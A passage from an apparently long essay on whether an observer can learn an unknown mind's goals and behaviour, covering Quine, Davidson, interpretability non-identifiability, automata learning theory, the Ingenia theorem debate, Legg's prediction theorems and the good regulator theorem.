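The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem in language decades earlier, in 1960. He imagined a linguist studying a people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might instead mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate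 "the same". If she translates it as "belonging with", the speaker's answer can still fit "undetached rabbit parts".

Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. He called this the indeterminacy of translation, and he held that there is no further fact about which manual is right. The linguist can keep an odd translation of one word by changing her translation of another, just as an observer can keep an odd reward function by changing the planner paired with it. Quine's conclusion is more controversial than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because he did not construct two complete rival manuals for a real language. Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations are complete, though much less plausible than Quine's "rabbit parts" translation.

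In the 1970s Donald Davidson described the same difficulty with beliefs. A speaker accepts a sentence because of what it means and what she believes, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world by the interpreter's own standards. If she accepts "es regnet" when it is raining, we assume that she has noticed the rain and that the sentence is about it.

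Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it rules out the anti-greedy tea drinker. But Davidson thought we cannot do without it. He argued that if we can't interpret a creature as mostly reasonable, we have no grounds for saying that it has beliefs or means anything. He also used this to argue against the possibility of wholly untranslatable ways of thinking. On his view, a being that always pursues what it least wants is not a possibility we still need to exclude, because describing it that way misuses the word "want".

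I find this a convincing reply to the degenerate explanations, but it doesn't correct aAlice's mistake. She is already charitable, because she assumes that people are sincere, reasonably consistent and usually act on what they say. She is wrong only about when they are sincere. Davidson compared the indeterminacy that remains after charity to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales that record the same temperatures. The difference between aAlice's reading and ours matters much more, because she would try to give people what they shout for at rallies.

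### Does it help to look inside?

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which behaviour leaves goals undetermined. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice decides to call. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two goals are opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same action. If we could read her program, we would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were good or bad.

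This works only if the program's parts have accurate names, such as "cards" and "chance of winning". A brain's parts have no such names. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes between seeing an agent's algorithm and knowing what its parts mean. Suppose we want to label an algorithm's three connected modules "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". We could swap the first two labels and keep the same diagram. We could also shrink the beliefs and preferences to wires and count everything else as the action selector, which gives us the indifferent explanation again. Armstrong suggests adding requirements, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and each requirement rules out some of the possible labellings.

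A reader of the post suggested that an observer who had never met a human might still discover human goals, because goals can make behaviour much easier to describe. When ice hockey teams switch ends after the first period, for example, the simplest description of the change is that each team now wants to score in the other net. Armstrong agreed that an observer might discover goals this way and thought the idea worth testing.

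Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find understandable algorithms inside neural networks, have run into a version of the problem that doesn't involve goals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of what a network does can meet the field's standards. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence allows only one value for it, and the paper applies the term to explanations. The researchers used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

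Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two input pairs that give 1. The researchers first ran every possible sub-network, or circuit, on its own. They found 85 that always gave the right answer, and they could interpret the neurons of each one as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that carried out the intermediate steps. A set of neurons counted as a match only if changing them had exactly the effect on the output that the algorithm implied. They found 159 different matches in total, with some for each algorithm.

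Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to show why choosing the simplest explanation fails and what might work better. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either part alone reproduces the behaviour, and neither is simpler than the other. But if we switch B on while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation that leaves out B cannot account for. Only the explanation with both parts passes every test of this kind. Stricter experiments can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, though Méloux and colleagues'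 second search already used interventions and still found many matches.

These were toy networks, and the paper says that large language models might be different. Later work suggests that the ambiguity persists, but findings differ on how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that the circuits are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it found are not interchangeable in this way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons in three families of language models and finds that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points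 out that the same circuit has different correct descriptions at different levels of detail, so part of the ambiguity may be unavoidable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control it. That seems right for many engineering purposes, but it is less reassuring about goals. Someone who wants to help the tea drinker has to decide what to bring her, and two explanations that predict her behaviour equally well may support different choices of drink.

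## How much observation does it take to learn an unknown mind?

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer the agent's complete policy. A real observer sees only part of what a mind does and has to predict the rest. If she cares only about behaviour, she doesn't have to choose between the rival explanations of the tea drinker. But she still needs enough evidence to predict well and a practical way to turn that evidence into a model.

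### Experiments on a sealed machine

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter could learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. A state includes everything about the machine's past that can affect what it does next. Each press moves the machine to a new state by a fixed rule, and the new state determines the output.

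Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the number of states is unknown. Suppose the observer presses buttons a thousand times and finds a machine that fits every output. A second machine with more states could give the same outputs while counting the presses, then do something different on press 1,001. Nothing she has seen rules it out. A longer experiment would rule out that machine, but not one that changes its behaviour even later.

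If she knows that the machine has at most n states, and she can return it to its starting state at any time, she can learn how it behaves with a finite experiment. If two machines of this size ever behave differently, they will do so within some sequence of fewer than 2n presses, so she can try every sequence of 2n − 1 presses. With two buttons, there are about half a million such sequences for a machine with ten states and about 10^25 for one with 42.

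A combination lock shows that a small machine can be this hard to identify. The observer presses reset and types a string of 0s and 1s, and a lamp lights if she has typed exactly the right 40 digits. The lock needs only 42 states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 40, and one for any string that has gone wrong.

There are 2^40 possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion, and each wrong code she tries rules out only itself. Whatever her strategy, in the worst case she tries every code but one and the lamp stays dark throughout. At one code a second, trying them all would take about 35,000 years. At a billion codes a second, it would take only 18 minutes. But at that speed an 80-digit code would take 38 million years, even though the lock would have only 82 states.

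The lock is hard to identify because the lamp doesn't show when a guess is partly right. If the lock also clicked after each correct digit, she could work out the digits one at a time and would need at most 40 attempts. Minds often give this kind of partial feedback. For example, a person with a sore subject usually looks uncomfortable when a conversation gets close to it.

### Learning without a deadline

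In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a standard of success that has no deadline. The learner sees one example after another and guesses after each one. She identifies a machine "in the limit" if she eventually settles on a correct description and never changes it, even if she doesn't know that she has found it.

By this standard, she can learn any machine with finitely many states. She lists all such machines, smallest first, and always guesses the first one that fits every example so far. If every possible example eventually appears, each wrong machine ahead of the right one will conflict with some example. This doesn't contradict Moore's theorem, because she can never be sure that her latest guess is final. With the combination lock, she could keep guessing "the lamp never lights" for any length of time before the code appeared.

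Gold also showed that it matters whether the learner sees what doesn't happen. Imagine a guest in a country with infinitely many dishes. She might eat everything, or only the dishes on some finite list. Her host sees what she eats but never sees her refuse a dish. He wants a method of learning what she eats that would work for every possible guest. If she eats only rice, he must eventually guess "only rice", and if she then starts eating noodles as well, he must eventually guess "only rice and noodles". A guest who eats everything could keep adding a new dish each time he made up his mind, so he would never settle on the right answer.

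Some linguists have used this result to argue that children are born with assumptions about language, because they hear many correct sentences but few corrections. An observer who sees how a mind responds to a situation usually has more information than a child learning a language, because seeing one response rules out the others.

Gold showed that no single program can identify every computable rule in the limit, even with unlimited time. A list of all programs would include some that never return an answer, and the learner has no general way to remove them. A different learner might still succeed on the rules that the first one fails to learn.

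### Learning to within a tolerance

Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning adds a time limit and allows some mistakes. The learner receives examples at random from a fixed source. Her method must have a high probability of finding a model that is rarely wrong about further examples from the same source. Researchers call such a model "probably approximately correct". The method must run in polynomial time and work whatever the source is.

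If we ignore computing time for a moment, we can calculate how many examples are enough. Suppose the learner knows that the right model is one of N candidates, and she picks any candidate that fits all m of her examples. A candidate that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m of fitting them all. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^m, and this is no more than δ if

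m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For example, a machine with 1,000 states, two buttons and one lamp is one of at most 1000^2000 × 2^1000 candidates. About 145,000 examples are enough for the observer to be right nine times out of ten, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling short of that accuracy.

The number of candidates enters the formula only through its logarithm, so the evidence needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the model. Suppose an observer's model would fill all 10^15 bits of her storage. About 7 × 10^15 examples would be enough, and at a billion a second she could collect them in 80 days. But if she had to watch the mind live and saw one independent example a second, collecting them would take about 220 million years. She could manage with far fewer examples if she knew more about the mind in advance.

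Valiant's standard also makes the combination lock easy to learn, in a sense. If codes arrive at random, the prediction "the lamp never lights" is wrong about one time in a trillion. If the learner instead watches the owner open the lock every morning, her examples include the code. She fails only if she learns from one source of examples and has to predict another, like neighbours who have known a man only on land and have to predict how he will act in a shipwreck.

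### Questions and counterexamples

Although 145,000 examples are enough, the observer still has to find the 1,000-state machine that fits them, and she can't try all 1000^2000 candidates. In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm that finds the machine quickly if the observer can ask two kinds of question. These are called membership queries and equivalence queries (University of Oxford lecture notes, 2017). In a membership query, she chooses an input and a teacher tells her how the machine responds. In an equivalence query, she proposes a complete model, and the teacher either confirms it or gives her a counterexample, an input on which the model is wrong.

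Suppose a lamp is on whenever the number of button presses since the last reset is a multiple of three. The learner finds that the lamp is on before any presses, off after one and off after two. She guesses that the first press turns it off for good, and the teacher replies that it is on after three presses.

The learner had treated "one press" and "two presses" as the same state, because the lamp was off in both cases. But one further press leaves it off in the first case and turns it on in the second, so the states must be different. She therefore adds a column to her records for what happens after one more press:

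| Presses since reset | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | Off |
| 1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On |
| 3 | On | Off |

The rows for 0 and 3 presses are identical, so she treats them as one state. The table now shows three states and how each press leads from one to the next, and her second guess is correct. Slides from Kyoto University's *Learning with queries* call this an observation table. In general, its rows are histories and its columns are possible continuations. Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation produces the same results after both.

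Every counterexample reveals at least one state that the learner had missed, so she needs fewer than n counterexamples to learn a machine with n states. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. With Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire's refinements, learning a machine with 1,000 states and two buttons takes roughly two million questions, which our observer could ask in a few thousandths of a second.

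The learner relies heavily on equivalence queries. With the combination lock, she starts by guessing that the lamp never lights, and the teacher must reply with the code. This saves her a search through a trillion codes, and she needs only a few thousand more questions to work out the rest. According to notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone can never identify the machine, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers. The learner could eventually identify it with equivalence queries alone, by proposing every machine in turn.

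Few minds have a teacher who can check a complete theory of them. Slides from Radboud University describe the same problem with real machines, where the teacher is imperfect and it is unclear how to check a proposed model. They include a version of the algorithm in which the teacher may also answer "don't care", so the learner doesn't have to get every input right.

The learner can also test each guess on random examples and treat any failure as a counterexample. The resulting model is no longer guaranteed to be exact, but it is probably approximately correct, which is Valiant's standard. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares these two standards for a range of learning problems. With random tests, the learner would almost certainly miss the code of the lock and keep her guess that the lamp never lights. That guess meets Valiant's standard, but it doesn't help someone who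 wants to open the door.

### Watching without asking

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that the questions are essential. Unless some standard ciphers are insecure, a learner who only receives random examples cannot learn finite-state machines in polynomial time, or even do slightly better than guessing. Earlier hardness results applied to learners who must write their model as a small machine of the same kind, but this one applies to any model the learner can run efficiently.

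The proof relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, we encrypt a number by cubing it, dividing by 55 and keeping the remainder. So 2 becomes 8, and 7 becomes 13. A machine with the secret key turns 8 back into 2 and 13 back into 7.

Suppose a learner watches this machine decrypt random numbers and tries to predict whether its next answer will be odd or even. She could produce such examples herself, because she can encrypt 7 as 13 and know that the machine would decrypt 13 to 7. If she could learn to predict the machine from these examples, she could do so without ever seeing it, and she would have broken the cipher. Breaking it is easy with 55 but, as with the squaring responder, nobody knows how to do it when the number is large enough.

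Decryption normally takes more working memory than a small finite-state machine has. Kearns and Valiant solved this by adding to each example intermediate results that anyone could calculate, and then repeating the whole input many times so that the machine can do a little of the work on each pass.

Angluin's learner can learn the same machine because it can ask about inputs that would never occur naturally. It could change the number halfway through the repetitions and see whether the answer changes. The response may reveal what the machine had stored in memory at that point. Someone who only watches the machine decrypt properly formed messages never sees such responses. Psychologists similarly show people optical illusions, which reveal more about how vision works than another ordinary view of a street.

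Even an observer who can ask any question she likes can't feasibly learn the keyed responder described earlier, whose answers are pseudorandom. This is consistent with Angluin's result because her algorithm's running time grows with the number of states, and the keyed responder has an enormous number of them. A machine with b bits of memory can have 2^b states, so 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a mind with a large memory, an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states may therefore still be too slow to be practical. The observer would need to find structure that lets her describe many states at once.

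Questions can also change the thing she is studying. Moore described a machine in which any two states can be told apart, but no single experiment is guaranteed to reveal which state it started in. Suppose it starts in A, B or C. Pressing the first button sends A and C to the same state, while pressing the second sends A and B to the same state. If it started in A, she can rule out B or C but never both, because whichever button she presses first destroys the evidence she would need to rule out the other. Similarly, we can see how a friend reacts to a surprise party or how he reacts to hearing about it beforehand, but not both for the same party.

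Angluin's algorithm avoids this problem by resetting the machine before every question. Rivest and Schapire later showed how a learner can do without resets in many cases by using homing sequences, which are series of inputs whose outputs reveal the machine's final state. This works when the machine can return to its earlier states, but it doesn't help with a person who has heard a joke and can't go back to not having heard it.

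### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of argument to human beings. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. Their proof, which they call the Ingenia theorem, is meant to show that an imagined engineer, Dr Ingenia, would fail even under idealised conditions that remove many of the practical difficulties. They were writing about attempts to build AI, but an observer who wants to predict people from records of their behaviour faces the same task.

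The theorem concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and she has a limit K on the length of her program. She must find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would count as human-like in s. A behaviour chosen at random from B would count as human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. The program only has to do better than this by a margin ε(n) that doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and Ingenia's method only has to find such a program some of the time.

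Van Rooij and colleagues show that a method for this problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In that problem, we receive sample questions with their yes-or-no answers. We know that either some short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and we have to decide which. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, we could give it the samples and test the program it produced on new ones. If that program did better than chance, we would know we were in the first case. So under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method of this kind exists.

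In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal discussion, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. For example, chess players' moves nearly always follow the rules of chess. A method that works for human behaviour might therefore fail on Hirahara's samples, and then it couldn't be used to solve his problem.

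Guerzhoy adds that if the proof ruled out learning human behaviour, it would also rule out learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, because we could replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" without changing the mathematics. But neural networks learned to classify ImageNet more than a decade ago. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial.

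This objection seems to refute the broad claim. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek of a talk by van Rooij gives a more careful version of the claim, that learning a model of human cognition from examples is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is much easier to defend, but Guerzhoy points out that it adds little about humans in particular. Valiant's work had already led to the conclusion that some efficiently computable rules are not efficiently learnable.

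The small margin in the definition also makes the broad claim harder to defend. A phone keyboard suggests the correct next word far more often than a random choice from the dictionary would, so a limited program can already beat chance at predicting some human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about how the difficulty grows with the size of the situation, which success with short messages doesn't settle. But they would then have to show that long stretches of human behaviour are hard to predict in the relevant way.

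One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes cases as hard as any, since people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including one that encrypts messages. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include their written steps. The procedures may also be ones that someone has already written as computer programs. If the data leave out the written steps and the secret key, some of the answers will be unpredictable, but he doubts that this is an interesting fact about human cognition. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable.

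*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory* (2026) also treats the proof of the Ingenia theorem as flawed, but it cites Guerzhoy's criticism, so it isn't fully independent support. Its wider aim is to sort objections to language models by whether they concern uncomputability, intractability, unlearnability, limited representational capacity or a category error. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, suggested that complexity barriers may help explain why neuroscientists have found so few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour. Like van Rooij's argument, this one has to show that real brains are among the hard cases, since weak measurements or poorly chosen categories could also explain the missing links.

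### From the worst case to one mind

A worst-case theorem shows that every efficient method fails on at least one member of a class, but not which one. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia argument to claiming that a particular logic puzzle is hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles. In SAT, the best-known such class, we have to make a long list of conditions true at the same time. But if each condition involves only two variables, there is a fast method, however long the list is.

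No single mind can be hard to learn in this formal sense. If a good, efficient model of it exists, so does a "learner" that ignores all evidence and always outputs that model. This learner succeeds with that mind only by luck, and it is useless with others. Hardness is meaningful only when the observer doesn't know in advance which of many minds she is facing.

Her assumptions therefore matter as much as her evidence. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the No Free Lunch theorems among the basic limits on learning from experience. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average, so a method can only do better on some problems by doing worse on others. Machine-learning researchers call the assumptions built into a method its inductive bias. For example, networks that detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image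 do well on photographs because photographs tend to contain such patterns. Whether an observer's inductive bias suits an alien mind depends on what that mind is like, so no general theorem can settle it.

The hardness results still imply that, if the cryptographers' assumptions hold, no efficient method is guaranteed to learn every mind that has a short description. A method that works on one kind of mind may also fail on another.

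*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities because its results mostly concern fully general solutions to problems of unlimited size. This is a fair warning about the Ingenia theorem, but it is too sweeping as a general claim. Banks rely on the difficulty of particular calculations every day. They can do this because cryptographers choose keys at random from a range in which they believe nearly every key, not just some, is hard to find.

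Nobody has shown that minds are typically hard in this way. Evolution and upbringing don't shape a person's habits the way a cryptographer chooses a key, and those habits often provide partial clues, which the combination lock does not. But a mind can contain a cipher. For example, an alien spy who has memorised a key might be impossible to predict when she writes home in code, but no harder to predict than anyone else in her other behaviour.

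## Must a model be as complex as the mind it models?

An observer who learns how a mind works has to store what she learns in a model. The model only has to let her answer her questions about the mind, and it may turn out smaller than the mind, about the same size, or even larger. Many people assume that only an equally complex mind could hold a good model of a complex one, which is natural, since an exact copy of a mind is as complex as the original. If they were right, an observer could not model a mind far more complex than her own, however long she studied it.

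### Simple predictors of complex sequences

The theorems people cite for this assumption come from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg was looking for a practical replacement for Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that learns to predict any sequence a computer could generate, but that no computer can carry out.

In Legg's setting, a program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is another program, which reads the sequence so far and always guesses the next digit. Like Gold's learner, it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, storage and data. He writes K for the Kolmogorov complexity of a program or a sequence.

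Under these rules, the observer never needs a predictor much more complex than the sequence. She can predict the next digit by taking the shortest program that generates the sequence and running it one digit further than she has seen.

A model can often be far simpler than the mind it models. Suppose a sequence starts with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s forever. Its complexity is about a million bits, but the predictor "always guess 0" makes about half a million mistakes and then never makes another. The same predictor would still learn the sequence if it started with a billion tosses or a trillion, so a trivial predictor can learn sequences of arbitrarily high complexity.

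The predictor in that example gets all of the complex part wrong, but a short program can also learn to predict a complex sequence. Suppose the sequence repeats the same million tosses forever. A short program that looks for the shortest repeating block will predict every toss correctly from soon after the second round begins. It gets the million bits from the sequence, so it doesn't need to contain them at the start.

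### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

No predictor can learn every sequence, though. For any predictor p, we can build a binary sequence that p gets wrong at every digit by making each digit the opposite of what p predicts from the digits before it. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 fails on 1111..., and one that starts with 0 and then repeats the previous digit fails on 1010...

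The sequence ω that defeats p is also no more complex than p, apart from a constant c. To generate ω, a program needs only a copy of p and a fixed instruction to reverse each guess, so

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor p. The generating program can calculate the odds of each guess and output the digit p is less likely to guess, so p does no better than chance.

Legg's main theorem follows in a few steps. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It doesn't learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than n. But ω is at most c bits more complex than p. Therefore

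K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must have about that complexity itself.

Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits and predicts with one that fits the digits so far. Some of these programs eventually stop producing digits, and no general method can identify them in advance. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that never stop producing digits. Once that many have produced enough digits, the predictor can ignore the rest. Writing this number down takes about n bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. The predictor uses these bits only to avoid waiting for programs that will produce no more digits, not to describe the sequences.

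We know that the right number exists, but for large n we can't prove which number it is. Suppose we could prove that a particular predictor p learns every sequence up to complexity n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one like this, and print p. But p has a complexity of about n, so a program much shorter than n bits can't print it. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 typed characters. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the theorem rules out only proofs of one very demanding guarantee, and we may still be able to prove that a predictor learns a narrower class of sequences.

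### One mind and every mind

Legg's main theorem applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. An observer who wants to predict one mind doesn't need such a general predictor, only one that works for that mind.

People discussing AI online sometimes overlook this difference. They cite Legg as having proved that a computable learner must be as complex as the complex sequences it predicts. They infer that AI systems will inevitably become more complicated and harder to interpret as they improve, and that the hope of fully understanding one was always mistaken.

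The first step contradicts Legg's own example of the trivial predictor. The argument also depends on the assumption that a capable AI has to predict every sequence up to some complexity, but the AI only has to predict the ones it encounters. A complex program also isn't necessarily hard to understand. For example, a telephone directory has a high Kolmogorov complexity and anyone can read it. Nor is a short program always useful to an observer, since the squaring responder's one-line program is of little use without the secret factors. Capable AI systems may well be hard to interpret, because they store a great deal of knowledge in a form people find hard to read. But that depends on how training arranges the knowledge, which Legg's theorem doesn't cover.

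A better argument for the assumption would use a single sequence that no simple predictor can learn. Legg proves that such sequences exist. He combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into one that always copies whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, then constructs a sequence in which every digit differs from the combined predictor's guess. The predictor being copied is wrong each time, so eventually another has the fewest mistakes, gets copied, and makes mistakes too. Since there are only finitely many predictors, they all keep making mistakes forever. No predictor shorter than n bits can learn this sequence, yet the sequence's complexity is only slightly more than n.

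### Feasible minds have a simple predictor

No physical mind could keep producing one of these sequences. Legg shows that one simple predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough, producing the nth digit within 2^n steps from some point on.

After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It discards any program that hasn't produced n + 1 digits or whose first n digits don't match the ones it has seen. It then takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and guesses that program's next digit.

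Like Gold's learner for finite-state machines, the predictor eventually rejects every wrong program that comes before the right one, and then makes no more mistakes. Its time limit also keeps it from waiting forever on programs that never produce an output.

The limit of 2^n steps is very high. Suppose an artificial mind carries out 10^20 operations for each yes-or-no decision. By its 73rd decision it has carried out 7.3 × 10^21, which is less than 2^73, or about 9.4 × 10^21. The limit doubles with each further decision, so the mind's total stays below it. A Turing machine would take more steps to do the same work, but its total would still fall below the limit at a later decision. If the mind also responds to its surroundings, the observer can give each program a record of what the mind has perceived.

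If a mind is computable and runs at a roughly steady speed, its complexity doesn't prevent a simple predictor from learning it. But the predictor is very slow. To make a single guess after 100 digits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, which is 2^202 steps in all, or about 6.4 × 10^60. At 10^18 steps a second, that would take about 2 × 10^35 years.

She would get very little for this effort, because 100 bits is only about a dozen typed characters. If the mind's shortest program is a million bits long, the predictor won't try that program until it has seen a million digits, and each guess will then take about 2^2,000,002 steps. For a mind that could physically exist, then, the obstacle is getting enough data to single out the right program and enough time to find it, not a need for every predictor to be large.

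The keyed responder illustrates the same point. Legg's predictor could in principle learn its answers, but the observer still can't search through the keys.

Legg's predictor also has a time advantage over the minds it learns. He notes that his main theorem still holds if complexity includes running time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. For any simple, fast method of prediction, there is a sequence nearly as simple and nearly as fast to generate that the method fails to predict. An observer therefore can't have one such method for all minds, though she may still have a good one for the mind she is studying.

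### What a regulator needs to contain

Legg's predictor starts small, but by the time it has learned a mind, it stores everything it has seen and runs a program that may be very long. An observer with finite storage therefore has to consider how large the finished model will be. A model of the table of coin tosses described earlier has to be nearly as large as the table.

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, seems to suggest something similar for systems in general. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. Later writers often repeat the title as if it were the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, states that every good regulator must contain a model of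 the system, though it denies that this tells us anything about consciousness.

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) explains that the theorem itself covers only the simplest of the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, and that it assumes these regulators know the system's state perfectly.

Suppose a hotel porter wants to keep the guests dry. When it rains, he can hand out black or blue umbrellas, which work equally well. If he picks the colour at random, he is a good regulator but an unnecessarily complicated one. A simpler porter always hands out black umbrellas when it rains and nothing when it's sunny. Each state of the weather corresponds to one action, and in this sense the porter is a model of the weather.

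Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree with earlier critics that the theorem doesn't justify its title, because it leaves out regulators like the first porter. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that a model must be as complex as the system. The simpler porter has only two actions, while the atmosphere has an enormous number of possible states. His "model" is a coarse-graining that divides those states into rain and no rain.

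Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. For a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, there is a set of combinations of thermostat state and room condition from which the temperature always stays in range. When the heater is on, the set includes some room conditions and excludes others. An observer can treat the included conditions as what the thermostat "believes" about the room. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with each new sensor reading, as a careful reasoner's would if the reasoner could also forget things. So an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model of its surroundings.

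But the model may be trivial. The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which is good at keeping a door open. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the way to design a regulator is to build a model first. A regulator can be much simpler than its surroundings if its task doesn't depend on most of what happens there.

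### The smallest memory for the best predictions

Prediction usually requires some memory. Physicists have worked out the smallest amount that allows the best possible predictions of a random process whose statistics don't change over time. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together all past histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, and call each group a causal state. An observer who knows the current causal state can forget the rest of the past without predicting any worse.

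Suppose a shopkeeper never takes two days off in a row. After a day off he always works, and after a working day he tosses a coin to decide. However long his work record is, the observer only has to remember whether he worked yesterday. There are two causal states, and he spends a third of his days in one and two thirds in the other. If p_i is the share of time spent in state i, the average memory required is

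C = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

which is about 0.92 bits here. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this quantity the statistical complexity.

*Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* explains why no equally good predictor can have fewer states. If a predictor treated histories from two different causal states as the same, it would make the same forecast for both. Their futures differ, so the forecast would be wrong for at least one of them. A predictor can make extra distinctions within a causal state, but it can't merge two causal states without losing accuracy. According to Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, the smallest model that predicts as well as possible is also unique, and working out the past from the present generally requires a different model.

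| What the shopkeeper does | What the observer has to remember | Causal states | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every day | Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
| Never takes two days off in a row | Whether he worked yesterday | 2 | 0.92 bits |
| Takes every Sunday off | The day of the week | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Works according to a hidden mood | How likely he is to be in a good mood | Infinitely many | About 7 bits if she rounds to whole percentages |

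The coin-tossing shopkeeper's record has high Kolmogorov complexity, but the observer does not need to remember any of it, because she only needs the correct odds for tomorrow. So if most of a mind's apparent complexity is noise, it can be easy to model that mind as well as anyone could.

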